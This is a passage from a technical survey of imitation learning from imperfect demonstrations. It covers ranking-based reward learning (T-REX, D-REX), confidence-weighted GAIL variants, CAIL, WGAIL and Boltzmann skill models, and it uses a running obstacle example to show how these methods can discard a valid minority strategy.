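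In real data, no two trajectories are identical and each pair may get only one label, so the same pair may never receive opposite labels. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) addresses the general form of this problem. Finite scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. When this condition fails, the paper adds a penalty that keeps the scores finite. A flexible reward network makes the problem worse because it can fit each random label separately.

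Forced choices also make real differences look smaller. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) studied this effect in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, for rewards that train language models. They used Rao and Kupper's extension of Bradley–Terry, in which a parameter θ sets how readily people declare a tie. With θ = 3, two equally good items tie half the time. If annotators who see a tie have to choose at random, the learned reward gap is always smaller than the true one. A true gap of 1 is learned as 0.77 when θ = 3. A forced choice could thus make the careless demonstration look closer in quality to the good ones than it is. In their experiments, fine-tuning with the model that allows ties worked better than fine-tuning with plain Bradley–Terry. Language models supplied the tie labels in these experiments because human datasets that record ties are scarce.

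*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple ways to handle ties: count a tie as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or ignore it. Counting half a win for each gives the balanced loss above, which pulls the two scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) instead uses models that reserve some probability for a tie, either Rao and Kupper's or a similar one by Davidson. In the 2022 paper's comparison of machine learning algorithms, however, Davidson's model fitted the data clearly worse than the simple rules did.

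*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the loss that penalizes the squared difference between the predicted rewards of two segments the teacher calls equal. In the paper's example, two simulated agents both fail to reach a goal and have a true reward of zero, but a reward network trained only on strict preferences scored them differently. Across ten simulated tasks and four existing methods, the extra term raised the average reward by 27% after extreme values were excluded. The teacher was a program that compared true rewards and declared a tie when they were close, so its ties were more reliable than a person's would be.

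Another approach does not need a ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that the theory behind ranked demonstrations guarantees improved performance, but not recovery of the rewards under which the true task's best policy is optimal. Its method instead uses an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function consistent with these limits. In the obstacle example, limits of 1 for the left-hand and right-hand drivers and 4 for the careless one would allow the two good routes to differ in return by at most 1. Two strategies can therefore both be rated near-optimal without anyone comparing them, but someone has to know the limits.

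How much a false gap matters depends on how the learned reward is used. In T-REX, the gap may only determine which of two good sides the final policy takes. But if a practitioner uses the same reward to choose demonstrations for cloning, the gap can remove a whole strategy from the data.

### D-REX: rankings from added noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for an annotator. They first explained why rankings help in theory. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each ranked pair rules out some of the possible weights. Under simplifying assumptions, a randomly chosen pair rules out about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven pairs would remove 99% of them. Sampling such pairs requires knowing the true reward, so their method, D-REX, generates substitute pairs.

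D-REX clones the demonstrations and runs the cloned policy with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level ε, the robot takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the clone. The method ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, treats runs at the same level as equal, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The idea is that features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad. This works only if the clone does better than random behavior and its performance falls as noise rises.

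In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, and D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Its return was 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, pointed out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same learned returns as 0%, 50% and 100%. In both cases, the middle run's return is halfway between the other two. They measured the relationship between noise and performance in ten games and robot tasks and found an S-shaped curve that varied from task to task. Fitting such a curve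 raised the correlation between the learned and true rewards to about 0.95 on three robot tasks, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work.

When two strategies are both valid, a more serious failure can occur and even the ranking can be wrong. In the obstacle example, the demonstrations earn an average return of 9.7, far more than random behavior could. But a clone trained on them with squared error outputs the average heading of −0.36 and always crashes, while a random heading between −1 and +1 clears the obstacle half the time.

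| Noise level | Chance of clearing the obstacle | D-REX's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | best |
| 0.5 | 25% | middle |
| 1 | 50% | worst |

On average, every comparison between noise levels now puts the two in the wrong order. The learned reward would be highest around −0.36, and reinforcement learning would train the robot to steer into the obstacle more reliably.

Let β be the probability that the clone picks a good action and q the share of all actions that are good. With noise ε, the probability of a good action is β(1 − ε) + qε, which falls as noise increases only if β is greater than q. In their theoretical analysis, Brown and colleagues assume a single optimal action in each state, so q is tiny when there are many actions. Additional good strategies raise q, and averaging over them lowers β. Here q is 0.5 and β is 0, so noise raises the probability of a good action.

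A complete reversal is less likely in a long task, because random actions rarely complete one. The clone and the random policy would probably both fail, so the ranking would reveal little about success. A clone that can represent both modes would avoid the problem, since it would clear the obstacle every time without noise.

The D-REX experiments did not test this. The robot policies used squared error, but each learned from a single trajectory of 1,000 steps, so there were no conflicting demonstrations to average. The games used ten demonstrations from one partly trained agent, and their actions were separate button presses, which a classifier does not average. A little noise still helped sometimes, because some noise-free clones got stuck in the games, for instance by never launching a new ball in Breakout. The team therefore set the lowest noise level for the games at 0.02.

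### Learning quality from labels

Other methods learn a score from a small labelled set and apply it to new demonstrations. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that experts can perform a task equally well in different ways. They argue that neither the variance of a person's actions nor similarity to an expert is enough to measure skill, and their method uses coarse labels of good, okay or bad.

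The method cuts each demonstration into segments and labels each segment by how far through the task it comes. An encoder network learns to place segments with the same label close together and those with different labels further apart. A second network, the critic, learns to score segments from pairs with different labels, using the same kind of loss as T-REX. To judge a new demonstration, the method scores its segments and counts how many have good scores.

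Ties cause less trouble here because the critic never has to rank two demonstrations with the same label. The encoder also helps when the labelled set contains good passes on both sides of the obstacle, because training brings their encodings closer together however different their headings are. If the set contains only left-hand passes, the critic must extrapolate to score a new right-hand pass.

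Kuhar and colleagues tested the method on the Square task from robomimic, using the operators' Better, Okay and Worse groups as labels. In the harder version, they trained the critic on demonstrations from three operators and used it to pick the 50 best of 150 demonstrations by the other three. They then trained a recurrent policy on each selection. One alternative method, ELICIT, selects demonstrations that agree with a policy learned from good data.

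| Selection method | Demonstrations from the Better group (of 50) | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 | 20% |
| ELICIT | 23 | 38% |
| Preference loss alone | 27 | 38% |
| Learning to Discern | 39 | 44% |
| True labels | 50 | 46% |

On a physical robot that stacked blocks, selection by the critic gave 80% success in ten trials, compared with 50% for random selection.

Each group in robomimic has two operators, so in this test all the good training examples came from one person, and the critic could have learned that person's habits instead of quality. It still found most of the demonstrations by the other Better operator, which suggests that it learned something more general, perhaps smoothness or directness. But the two Better operators may have used the same strategy, so the test doesn't establish that the score transfers between strategies as well as between people. The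 method also accepts or rejects whole demonstrations, and Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that a poor one may contain useful segments.

The 2026 successors apply the same idea to far more data. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robots. For an expert demonstration, the model learns to predict progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1. It also learns to pick the better of two videos of the same task. Each pair contains either an expert's video and a failed one, or two videos with different recorded progress. Some of the worse videos are made by playing part of an expert's demonstration backward. Reversing the video creates rankings without an annotator, as D-REX does, but doesn't depend on a cloned policy that might crash.

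The comparisons improved the score considerably. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ordered failed, suboptimal and successful attempts on 976 new trajectories, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance. The correlation was 0.31 after training on progress alone, 0.54 after adding comparisons, and 0.64 after adding failed attempts. RoboReward, an earlier model that grades videos from 1 to 5, reached at most 0.50.

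The team also used the model to select training data. The model searched unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, and the team fine-tuned a policy on them. Averaged over two tasks, the policy's success rate was 4.5 times that of the best alternative method. The other methods often found segments of the right task, but more of these were failed or clumsy attempts.

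Robometer's training partly protects a second strategy, because every expert demonstration ends at a progress of 1 and the model isn't trained to rank one complete success above another at the same task. The model also receives the same number of frames from each video, so it can't use length as a shortcut for quality. But as with any record of success alone, if the careless driver's demonstration entered the data as an expert's, its target would also end at 1, and training would not push the model to score it lower.

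## Quality as confidence: weighting each action by the chance that it is optimal

A return is a single score for a whole demonstration, so it doesn't show how quality varies within it. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) point out that even professional basketball games average 14.3 turnovers, so recordings of experts contain many mistakes. They propose scoring each state-action pair by its confidence, the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy. A basketball fan can give such scores without being able to play well, so these labels may cost less than flawless demonstrations.

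When a state has several optimal actions, an action's confidence depends on its quality, how often the optimal demonstrators choose it, and what the other demonstrators do.

### From confidence to weights

Wu and colleagues treat the dataset as a mixture. A share α of the pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones, so the density of a pair x = (s, a) is

p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x).

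By Bayes' rule, the confidence is r(x) = α p_opt(x) / p(x). Rearranging gives

p_opt(x) = (r(x) / α) p(x).

Weighting each pair by r(x)/α therefore turns the mixed data into a sample of optimal behavior. The average confidence estimates α, so the weights average 1.

The same weights could go into behavioral cloning, but Wu and colleagues built them into generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrators. The policy runs in the environment and earns a reward of −log D(x), which is high for pairs that resemble the demonstrations. With weights, the discriminator maximizes

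E_learner[log D(x)] + E_data[(r(x) / α) log(1 − D(x))].

A demonstrated pair with a confidence of 0 drops out, and the policy learns to resemble the optimal share of the data.

### Predicting confidence from a few labels

Labelling every pair with a confidence would take a lot of work, so two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) first trains a classifier to predict the confidences of the unlabelled pairs and then runs weighted GAIL.

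Let g(x) be the classifier's output, which should be large for optimal pairs, and let ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) be the usual logistic loss. With separate samples of optimal and non-optimal pairs, training would minimize

α E_opt[ℓ(g)] + (1 − α) E_non[ℓ(−g)].

Only the mixture is available. But α p_opt equals r p, and (1 − α) p_non equals (1 − r) p, so the loss is the same as E_data[r ℓ(g) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g)]. Since ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g) = −g, this simplifies to

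−E[r(x) g(x)] + E[log(1 + e^(g(x)))].

Only the average that contains r(x) needs labels, and the other can use all the data. The predicted confidence of an unlabelled pair x is 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))).

When labels are scarce, a rare strategy may have no labels on or near its pairs, and training with this loss then drives their predicted confidence toward 0. This happens because the average over all the data always pushes g down, and only labelled pairs push it up.

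Suppose someone labels two of the ten demonstrations, giving a left-hand pass 0.9 and the careless one 0.2. A logistic classifier that uses only the heading as input then predicts 0.80 for the left-hand passes, 0.60 for the careless one and 0.03 for the right-hand passes. If the two demonstrations were chosen at random, they would include no right-hand pass 47% of the time. Labeling at least one demonstration of every visible kind of behavior would avoid this, but someone would have to notice the different kinds first.

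### IC-GAIL

Errors in the predicted confidences carry over into the policy. Wu and colleagues' other method, IC-GAIL, avoids the separate prediction step. It imitates the whole dataset by mixing the learner's state-action pairs, in proportion α, with the non-optimal part of the data, in proportion 1 − α. If the discriminator can't distinguish this mixture from the real data, the learner's pairs must match the optimal part, because the non-optimal part is the same in both.

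Nobody has a clean sample of non-optimal pairs, but labelled pairs weighted by 1 − r(x) can stand in for one. The discriminator maximizes

E_data[log(1 − D)] + α E_learner[log D] + E_labelled[(1 − r) log D].

If α, the learner's share, is small, the learner's pairs barely affect the discriminator and the policy gets little guidance. Wu and colleagues therefore raised α to 0.7 in their tests, although only about a third of the data was optimal. This biases the objective, but the method still reached near-optimal policies in four tasks.

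The tests used simulated robots learning to move. The data came in equal parts from a fully trained policy and two earlier versions of it, and 20% of the state-action pairs had confidence labels. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both did much better than GAIL without confidence, and better than weighted GAIL trained only on the labelled pairs. That version of weighted GAIL scored about 0.2 on the Walker2d robot and at least 0.4 on the others, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 1. IC-GAIL usually ended with a better policy than 2IWIL but took longer to train.

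The confidences in these tests came from a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations, not from people, so they estimated which policy a state-action pair came from rather than how good the action was. Wu and colleagues added random noise to the confidences on only one robot, where it did little harm. They did not test systematic bias, such as that of a labeler who distrusts unfamiliar ways of doing the task.

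### Two good actions with different confidence

Suppose going left or right at the obstacle is equally good, and half the data come from optimal demonstrators, who go left 90% of the time and right 10%. The other demonstrators go left half the time and lose return only later in the task. A hundred pairs recorded at the obstacle would divide as follows.

| Heading | From optimal demonstrators | From the others | Confidence | Weight r/α | Share after weighting |
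|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 45 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 90% |
| Right | 5 | 25 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 10% |

Going right gets about a quarter of the confidence of going left, although it returns just as much. Writing the confidence as odds shows why:

r(x) / (1 − r(x)) = [α / (1 − α)] × [p_opt(x) / p_non(x)].

The formula compares how often optimal and weaker demonstrators take an action. It reflects the action's quality only through whether optimal demonstrators ever take it. If the weaker demonstrators always went left, the confidence would be 0.47 for left and 1 for right, even though neither side had become better or worse. If the optimal demonstrators never went right, the confidence for right would be exactly 0.

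Most of the experiments on confidence could not have revealed this problem. In Wu and colleagues' tests, all the optimal pairs came from one trained policy, so there was no second group of experts who did the task differently. An action that this policy avoided was usually worse, so it was correct to give it low confidence.

A fair defense of confidence is that it is meant to recover the distribution of optimal behavior, not to grade demonstrations. It does this exactly, since the weighted data have the same 90/10 split as the optimal demonstrators and so include the right-hand strategy as often as experts use it. An exact confidence also gives no weight to an action that an optimal policy would not take, so the careless heading would get 0 however many people used it.

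This defense holds only when the number is used as a weight, not to accept or reject demonstrations. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep all 70 left-hand pairs and discard all 30 right-hand ones, including the five from optimal demonstrators.

The learner still has to handle the averaging problem even when the weights are correct. In the table, the unweighted mean heading is −0.4, which hits the obstacle, and the weighted mean is −0.8, which clears it. The weighted mean clears it only because the experts strongly prefer the left. If they had split evenly, weighting would have moved the mean to 0.

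Another reply is that human labelers would probably judge the action itself and ignore how often experts choose it. If a labeler gave the nine good passes a confidence of 1 and the careless one 0.2, weighting would cut the careless demonstration's share of the data from 10% to about 2% and keep the two routes in their original ratio of two to one. This is a good outcome, but the labels would then be quality ratings, not the probabilities in Bayes' rule. Since Wu and colleagues simulated their labeler, their results don't show whether people would supply ratings or probabilities.

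### Letting a ranking correct the weights

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) removed the need for confidence labels in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. Their method, CAIL, learns the weight w of each pair from how well the resulting model performs. It uses an inner loss L_in to train the imitation model, with parameters θ, on the weighted data. It then uses an outer loss L_out to evaluate the model against a small amount of separate information, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

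Each round has three steps, with small step sizes μ and κ:

1. Make a trial update of the model: θ′ = θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, w).
2. Adjust the weights to improve the trial model: w ← w − κ ∇_w L_out(θ′).
3. Go back to θ and make the real update with the new weights.

If the inner loss is a weighted sum of the losses ℓᵢ on individual pairs, the chain rule gives the change in one weight as

κ μ ∇L_out(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

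A pair's weight therefore rises when learning from it reduces the outer loss and falls when learning from it increases that loss. Zhang and colleagues proved that the outer loss never rises if the inner and outer gradients are similar enough and the model's step size is small enough. Reaching the best weights also requires the outer loss to be convex in the weights, which is hard to guarantee with neural networks.

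The implementation uses an imitation model related to GAIL, with a reward function inside the discriminator. The outer loss uses a ranking of a few trajectories and penalizes the model when its learned reward ranks two of them in the wrong order.

CAIL was tested on two simulated robots and on a robot arm, both simulated and physical, that had to carry a bottle past an obstacle. Each dataset ranged from near-optimal demonstrations to failures, and 5% of the trajectories were ranked. The table gives average returns. Higher is better, and most are negative because the tasks penalize effort and distance from the goal.

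| Task | CAIL | 2IWIL | No weighting | Best-performing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (simulated arm) | −7.8 | −23.1 | −25.9 | −4.3 |
| Ant (simulated walker) | 3,826 | 3,474 | 3,016 | 4,787 |
| Bottle, simulated arm | −62.9 | −120.6 | −237.0 | −35.4 |
| Bottle, physical arm | −34.3 | −52.4 | −597.8 | −31.1 |

CAIL had the highest return in all four tasks, but its lead over 2IWIL on Ant and the simulated arm could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.10). The comparison also put 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because it needs confidence values and Zhang and colleagues had only a ranking to derive them from. They spaced the values evenly from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, and acknowledge that these were probably inaccurate.

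On Reacher, CAIL performed about as well with two of the 200 trajectories ranked as with all of them. Its return was −8.0 with two, −7.3 with ten and −7.8 with all 200, while T-REX improved from −83.7 with two to −27.2 with all 200. Two ranked trajectories provide only one comparison, so CAIL apparently needed very little ranking information on this task.

Defenders of confidence can give a stronger reply by using the ranking, because it adds information about outcomes. Suppose the ranked trajectories include a left-hand pass, a right-hand pass and the careless one. If the pairs from the right-hand pass had too little weight, the learned reward might rate that pass below the careless one. The outer loss would then rise, and the update would tend to restore their weight, so rarity alone would no longer count against a strategy.

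Ties also distort the predicted returns less under CAIL's loss than under the Bradley–Terry loss. CAIL treats a tied pair as if the trajectory listed second were better, but the penalty disappears once that trajectory's predicted return is higher by 0.00001, so the loss does not push the gap any wider.

This protection depends on which trajectories someone ranks. If a strategy makes up 10% of 200 demonstrations, ten trajectories chosen at random for ranking will miss it about a third of the time. The outer loss then contains no direct evidence that the strategy works.

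The weights are also ambiguous as measures of quality. Zhang and colleagues define the best weights as those whose weighted data correspond to the policy with the highest return. In the obstacle example, a policy that always goes left returns 10, and so does one that uses both sides. By this definition, giving all the right-hand pairs a weight of 0 is therefore as good as weighting both sides equally. A pair can have a weight of 0 because it is harmful or because the policy can do equally well without it.

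### Weights from the discriminator

*Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents WGAIL, a method that calculates the weights from the two networks GAIL already trains. It uses no confidence labels or rankings.

The derivation starts with the problem of finding a policy that improves on the demonstrators' combined policy π while staying close to it. The solution weights each action by exp(A(s, a)/λ). The advantage A is how much better the action is than the demonstrators' average in that state, and λ sets how close the new policy must stay to π. This ideal weight would be the same for two equally good actions in the same state, however often each one appeared.

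The advantage depends on the unknown reward, however. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced it with log π(a | s), relying on earlier work that links the two in adversarial imitation. The weight then becomes π(a | s)^(1/λ), which depends only on how often demonstrators take the action. They estimate it from the discriminator's output D and the learner's policy π_θ:

w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1) π_θ(a | s)]^(1/(λ + 1)).

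With λ = 1 and perfect estimates, each demonstration's weight is the frequency of its heading: 0.6 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.1 for the careless one. The careless demonstration correctly ranks last, but each right-hand pass gets half the weight of a left-hand one. The three headings then account for 78%, 20% and 2% of the total weight. If three people had steered carelessly and only one had gone right, the careless heading would have ranked above the right-hand one.

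Wang and colleagues note that weighting makes unlikely actions even less likely. They defend this by arguing that optimal demonstrations tend to cluster, while mistakes differ from one another. That may be true when one expert policy supplies all the good data, but a rare good strategy could look much like an isolated mistake.

Tests on four simulated robots measured how far each robot traveled. When half the data came from an optimal policy, WGAIL reached 182 on Ant, compared with 130 for 2IWIL and 114 for plain GAIL. On Hopper, 2IWIL reached 17.5 and WGAIL 14.5. The labels for 2IWIL were again approximate, since every pair from the same policy had the same confidence. In a test on Ant with three stages of the same policy, the average weights rose with skill, from 0.007 to 0.141 to 0.587. WGAIL failed on Ant when an eighth or less of the data was optimal, and it improved only slightly on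 GAIL in most of the five Atari games.

### What later work kept and dropped

Later researchers mostly kept the weights and looked for other ways to set them. *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps Wu and colleagues' definition of confidence but calculates it from geometry. A movement straight toward the target gets high confidence, and one that points too far from the target counts as noise. The paper compares a version that ignores noise, as 2IWIL does, with one that penalizes it, as IC-GAIL does. In a simulated grasping task, ignoring noise raised average success by 30 percentage points over the same algorithm without confidence, and penalizing it raised average success by 40 points.

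Penalizing is riskier when the score is wrong, because the robot then learns to avoid a good action. Bu and colleagues found that too strict an angle caused some optimal movements to be treated as noise, which made the penalizing version perform worse. They also acknowledge that their rule has trouble with obstacles. If the goal lies directly behind the obstacle in the ten-demonstration example, the careless heading would get the highest confidence because it points most directly at the goal.

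Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, object that training the weights and the policy together can be unstable. They instead repair poor demonstrations before training, by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model trained on a small optimal set. They warn that too much noise makes the repaired data less varied. If the optimal set contained only left-hand passes, repair with a lot of noise could also turn a right-hand pass into a left-hand one.

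Work from 2025 and 2026 used weights for other purposes. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) showed that weighting every pair equally favors the most frequent behaviors. Their method also learns weights during training, but it aims to learn each behavior about as well as possible, so a rare behavior need not lose influence. However, they assume that different behaviors occur in separate sets of states, such as reaching left for objects on the left and right for objects on the right, so their analysis does not cover two strategies that compete in the same state.

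Two papers replace optimality with feasibility, meaning whether the robot can physically carry out the demonstrated motion. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gives a step a weight of 1 if its feasibility passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and drops the whole demonstration if it contains too long an infeasible stretch. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) also reduces the influence of infeasible demonstrations, without requiring confidence labels. Feasibility doesn't depend on how many people chose a route, so routes on both sides of the obstacle would pass, but the careless demonstration would pass too because the robot can steer at −0.6.

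*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) reports that weighting individual pairs remains common, and describes earlier work by the same team in which a neural network learned weights from the demonstrations. Large sets of hand-assigned confidence values have mostly disappeared. In November 2026, Pan and colleagues kept the 2019 definition almost unchanged but inferred confidence from differences between demonstrators, while also estimating the demonstrators' skill. An expert checks one to five pairs, solely to identify which of the two inferred groups is optimal.

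Their method uses the score differently from 2IWIL. It trains the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward −log(1 − r), and Pan and colleagues warn that maximizing this reward can concentrate the policy on a subset of the optimal actions. In the 90/10 example, the reward is 1.03 for left and 0.18 for right, so a policy that always goes left earns 1.03 on average, while the experts' mixture earns 0.94. Maximizing the reward therefore eliminates the right-hand strategy, which weighting the data by confidence would have preserved.

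Pan and colleagues prove that the policy recovers the full optimal behavior if no available policy can gain by concentrating in this way. The 90/10 example violates this condition. In practice, the method keeps retraining the score to treat the learner's own actions as suboptimal, which should lower the reward for an overused action and may partly offset the problem. But it also uses the highest-scoring pairs as a reference set of optimal behavior. In the 90/10 example, if half the data were selected, as in one of their tests, that set would contain only left-hand pairs.

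In experiments on four simulated robots, the method performed far better than WGAIL. On Ant, its average return was 6,085 when half the data was optimal, compared with 1,744 for WGAIL. When only a tenth was optimal, the average returns were 5,932 and 972. As in the 2019 tests, all the optimal data for each robot came from a single trained policy.

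## Quality as the demonstrator's skill: rationality and expertise estimates

Instead of rating each state-action pair, as confidence labels do, another approach rates the demonstrator, on the grounds that someone who acts well in most situations is probably worth copying in the rest. This approach needs few labels or none, because a dataset usually records who gave each demonstration. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) gives the example of learning chess from games by players of unknown strength. A learner that could identify the strong players could copy them and ignore the novices.

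Estimating demonstrators' skill from their actions requires a model of how unskilled demonstrators act. The usual models treat lack of skill as randomness, so a skilled demonstrator who makes an unusual but sound choice may look unskilled.

### The Boltzmann model

The most common model of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann model. It gives a trajectory ξ with return R(ξ) the probability

P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)),

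where the sum runs over all available trajectories ξ′. The number β ≥ 0 is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest return. If a driver could choose only between a good pass that returns 10 and the careless one that returns 7, the good pass would have a probability of 50% at β = 0, 57% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 1.

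The model comes from mathematical psychology, where Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. Researchers now use it widely in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it at each step, with the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and continuing well.

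People read β as skill because, in the model, a higher β never lowers the average return. The rate at which the average return rises with β equals the variance of the returns, which cannot be negative. *MAVRL* (2026), which simulates demonstrators with this formula, describes the coefficient as controlling "the degree of expert optimality". But if all the options have the same return, the variance is zero and β has no effect on the average return. Inferring skill from behavior also depends on having the right reward.

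### When a choice looks like noise

Suppose a learned reward correctly gives a left-hand pass 10 but wrongly gives a right-hand pass 9. Leave out the careless driver and fit one coefficient to the nine sound demonstrations, six on the left and three on the right. With only these two options, the model's probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), and the likelihood of the data is highest when this equals the observed share, 6/9. The odds e^β are then 2, so

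β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

According to this estimate, the drivers choose the worse side a third of the time. Random choice would give half the time, and a driver with a coefficient of 5 would choose it less than 1% of the time. The estimate therefore places nine optimal demonstrations closer to random choice than to expert driving.

With the correct reward, each side has a probability of 1/2 whatever β is. The likelihood of the nine choices is therefore always (1/2)⁹, so the choice of side can't be used to estimate skill. Evidence of skill would have to come from something else, such as none of the nine demonstrations hitting the obstacle.

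A reward that wrongly favors the left is quite likely in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* points out that maximum likelihood tends to assign more reward to frequent actions, even when they are not optimal. In this example, the data determine only the product of β and the reward gap, so a programmer who fixes β at 1 and fits the reward gets a gap of 0.69 in favor of the left.

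Giving each person a separate coefficient makes the problem worse. If the left is assumed to be better, the best fit gives the six left-hand drivers an unlimited β and the three right-hand drivers a β of 0. The probability of the nine choices is then 1 × (1/2)³, or 1/8, compared with 1/512 if the two sides are equal. If the right is assumed to be better, the six left-hand drivers are treated as random instead, and the probability is only 1/64. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the explanation with six experts and three people acting at random, because it treats the fewest people as random.

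Setting the coefficients in advance, from known limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, does not guarantee a good reward either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that this approach can fail even when using the same limits directly as constraints would determine the answer almost exactly. In the paper's constructed cases, an optimal demonstrator's return under the learned reward is below the maximum by at least a fixed amount, however informative the limits are.

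Assuming that every demonstrator is perfectly rational works for the nine sound demonstrations but fails when the careless one is included. As β goes to infinity, each demonstration implies that its trajectory is at least as good as every alternative. The demonstrations on the left imply that left is at least as good as right, and those on the right imply the opposite, so the two must be equally good. The careless demonstration implies that −0.6 is at least as good as either, so a reward consistent with all ten must rate the three headings equally.

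Most Bayesian methods need someone to set β by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of a wrong setting in small grid worlds, trying every assumed value on each of four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when β was set for a less rational demonstrator than the real one, so the most useful β was not an accurate measure of skill. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also separates β from a person's general ability. It studies people's comparisons of AI outputs and varies β so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less.

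### LESS and near-copies of a route

The Boltzmann model has another problem with multiple strategies, because its predictions depend on how many similar options each strategy contains. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two equally good routes to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two near-copies of the right-hand route are added, each of the four equally good routes gets a probability of 0.25. The predicted chance of going left therefore halves, even though the left-hand route is as good as before.

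Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar material around it:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′.

The similarity s decreases as a Gaussian with the distance between the two trajectories' features, such as length or distance from an obstacle. If the three right-hand routes count as fully similar to one another, each gets a third of its former weight, and the probability of the left-hand route returns to 0.5.

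Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on 77 online participants, who picked a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group saw the same left-hand route and three similar ones on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. Because the second group had only 37 people, the result is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the exact LESS figure.

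The same flaw affects learning from demonstrations. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated route when many alternatives resemble it, and too much when few do. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues recovered the true reward more reliably when they used the same model, LESS or Boltzmann, that the simulated people followed. In a test with 12 people guiding a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent results from single demonstrations in two of three tasks when the list of alternative trajectories was small. When the team pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent.

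Listing near-copies of an option can distort a skill estimate even when the reward is correct. If the only headings are −1, +1 and −0.6, the best-fit coefficient for all ten drivers is 0.50. If the modeler replaces −0.6 with ten nearly identical careless headings, each returning 7, the coefficient rises to 1.27. The drivers seem more skilled because the list has more bad options for them to avoid. LESS would remove most of this effect.

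However, LESS corrects only for the number of available routes and not for how many people took each one. If both sides have the same number of similar routes, and six people go left while three go right, the left still gets a reward 0.69 higher. Bobu and colleagues did not estimate individual skill, so their experiments do not show how a skilled person with a minority strategy would fare.

### ILEED: a shared policy and a rating for each person

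Beliaev and colleagues estimate skill without learning a reward. Their method, ILEED, fits one optimal policy π* for everyone, together with each person's expertise. It describes a state by a vector f(s) of the skills that the state requires, and a person i by a vector ωᵢ of abilities. The expertise of person i in state s is

ρᵢ(s) = sigmoid(f(s) · ωᵢ),

a number between 0 and 1. When there are K separate actions to choose from, the likelihood of an action is

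P(a | s, i) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K.

An expert follows π*, and a complete novice picks uniformly at random. Training adjusts the policy and the ratings together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, and the robot then uses only π*. For continuous actions, π* is a mixture of several Gaussians. The model divides each Gaussian's variance by ρ, so lower expertise widens the Gaussian but does not move its center or change how often it is used.

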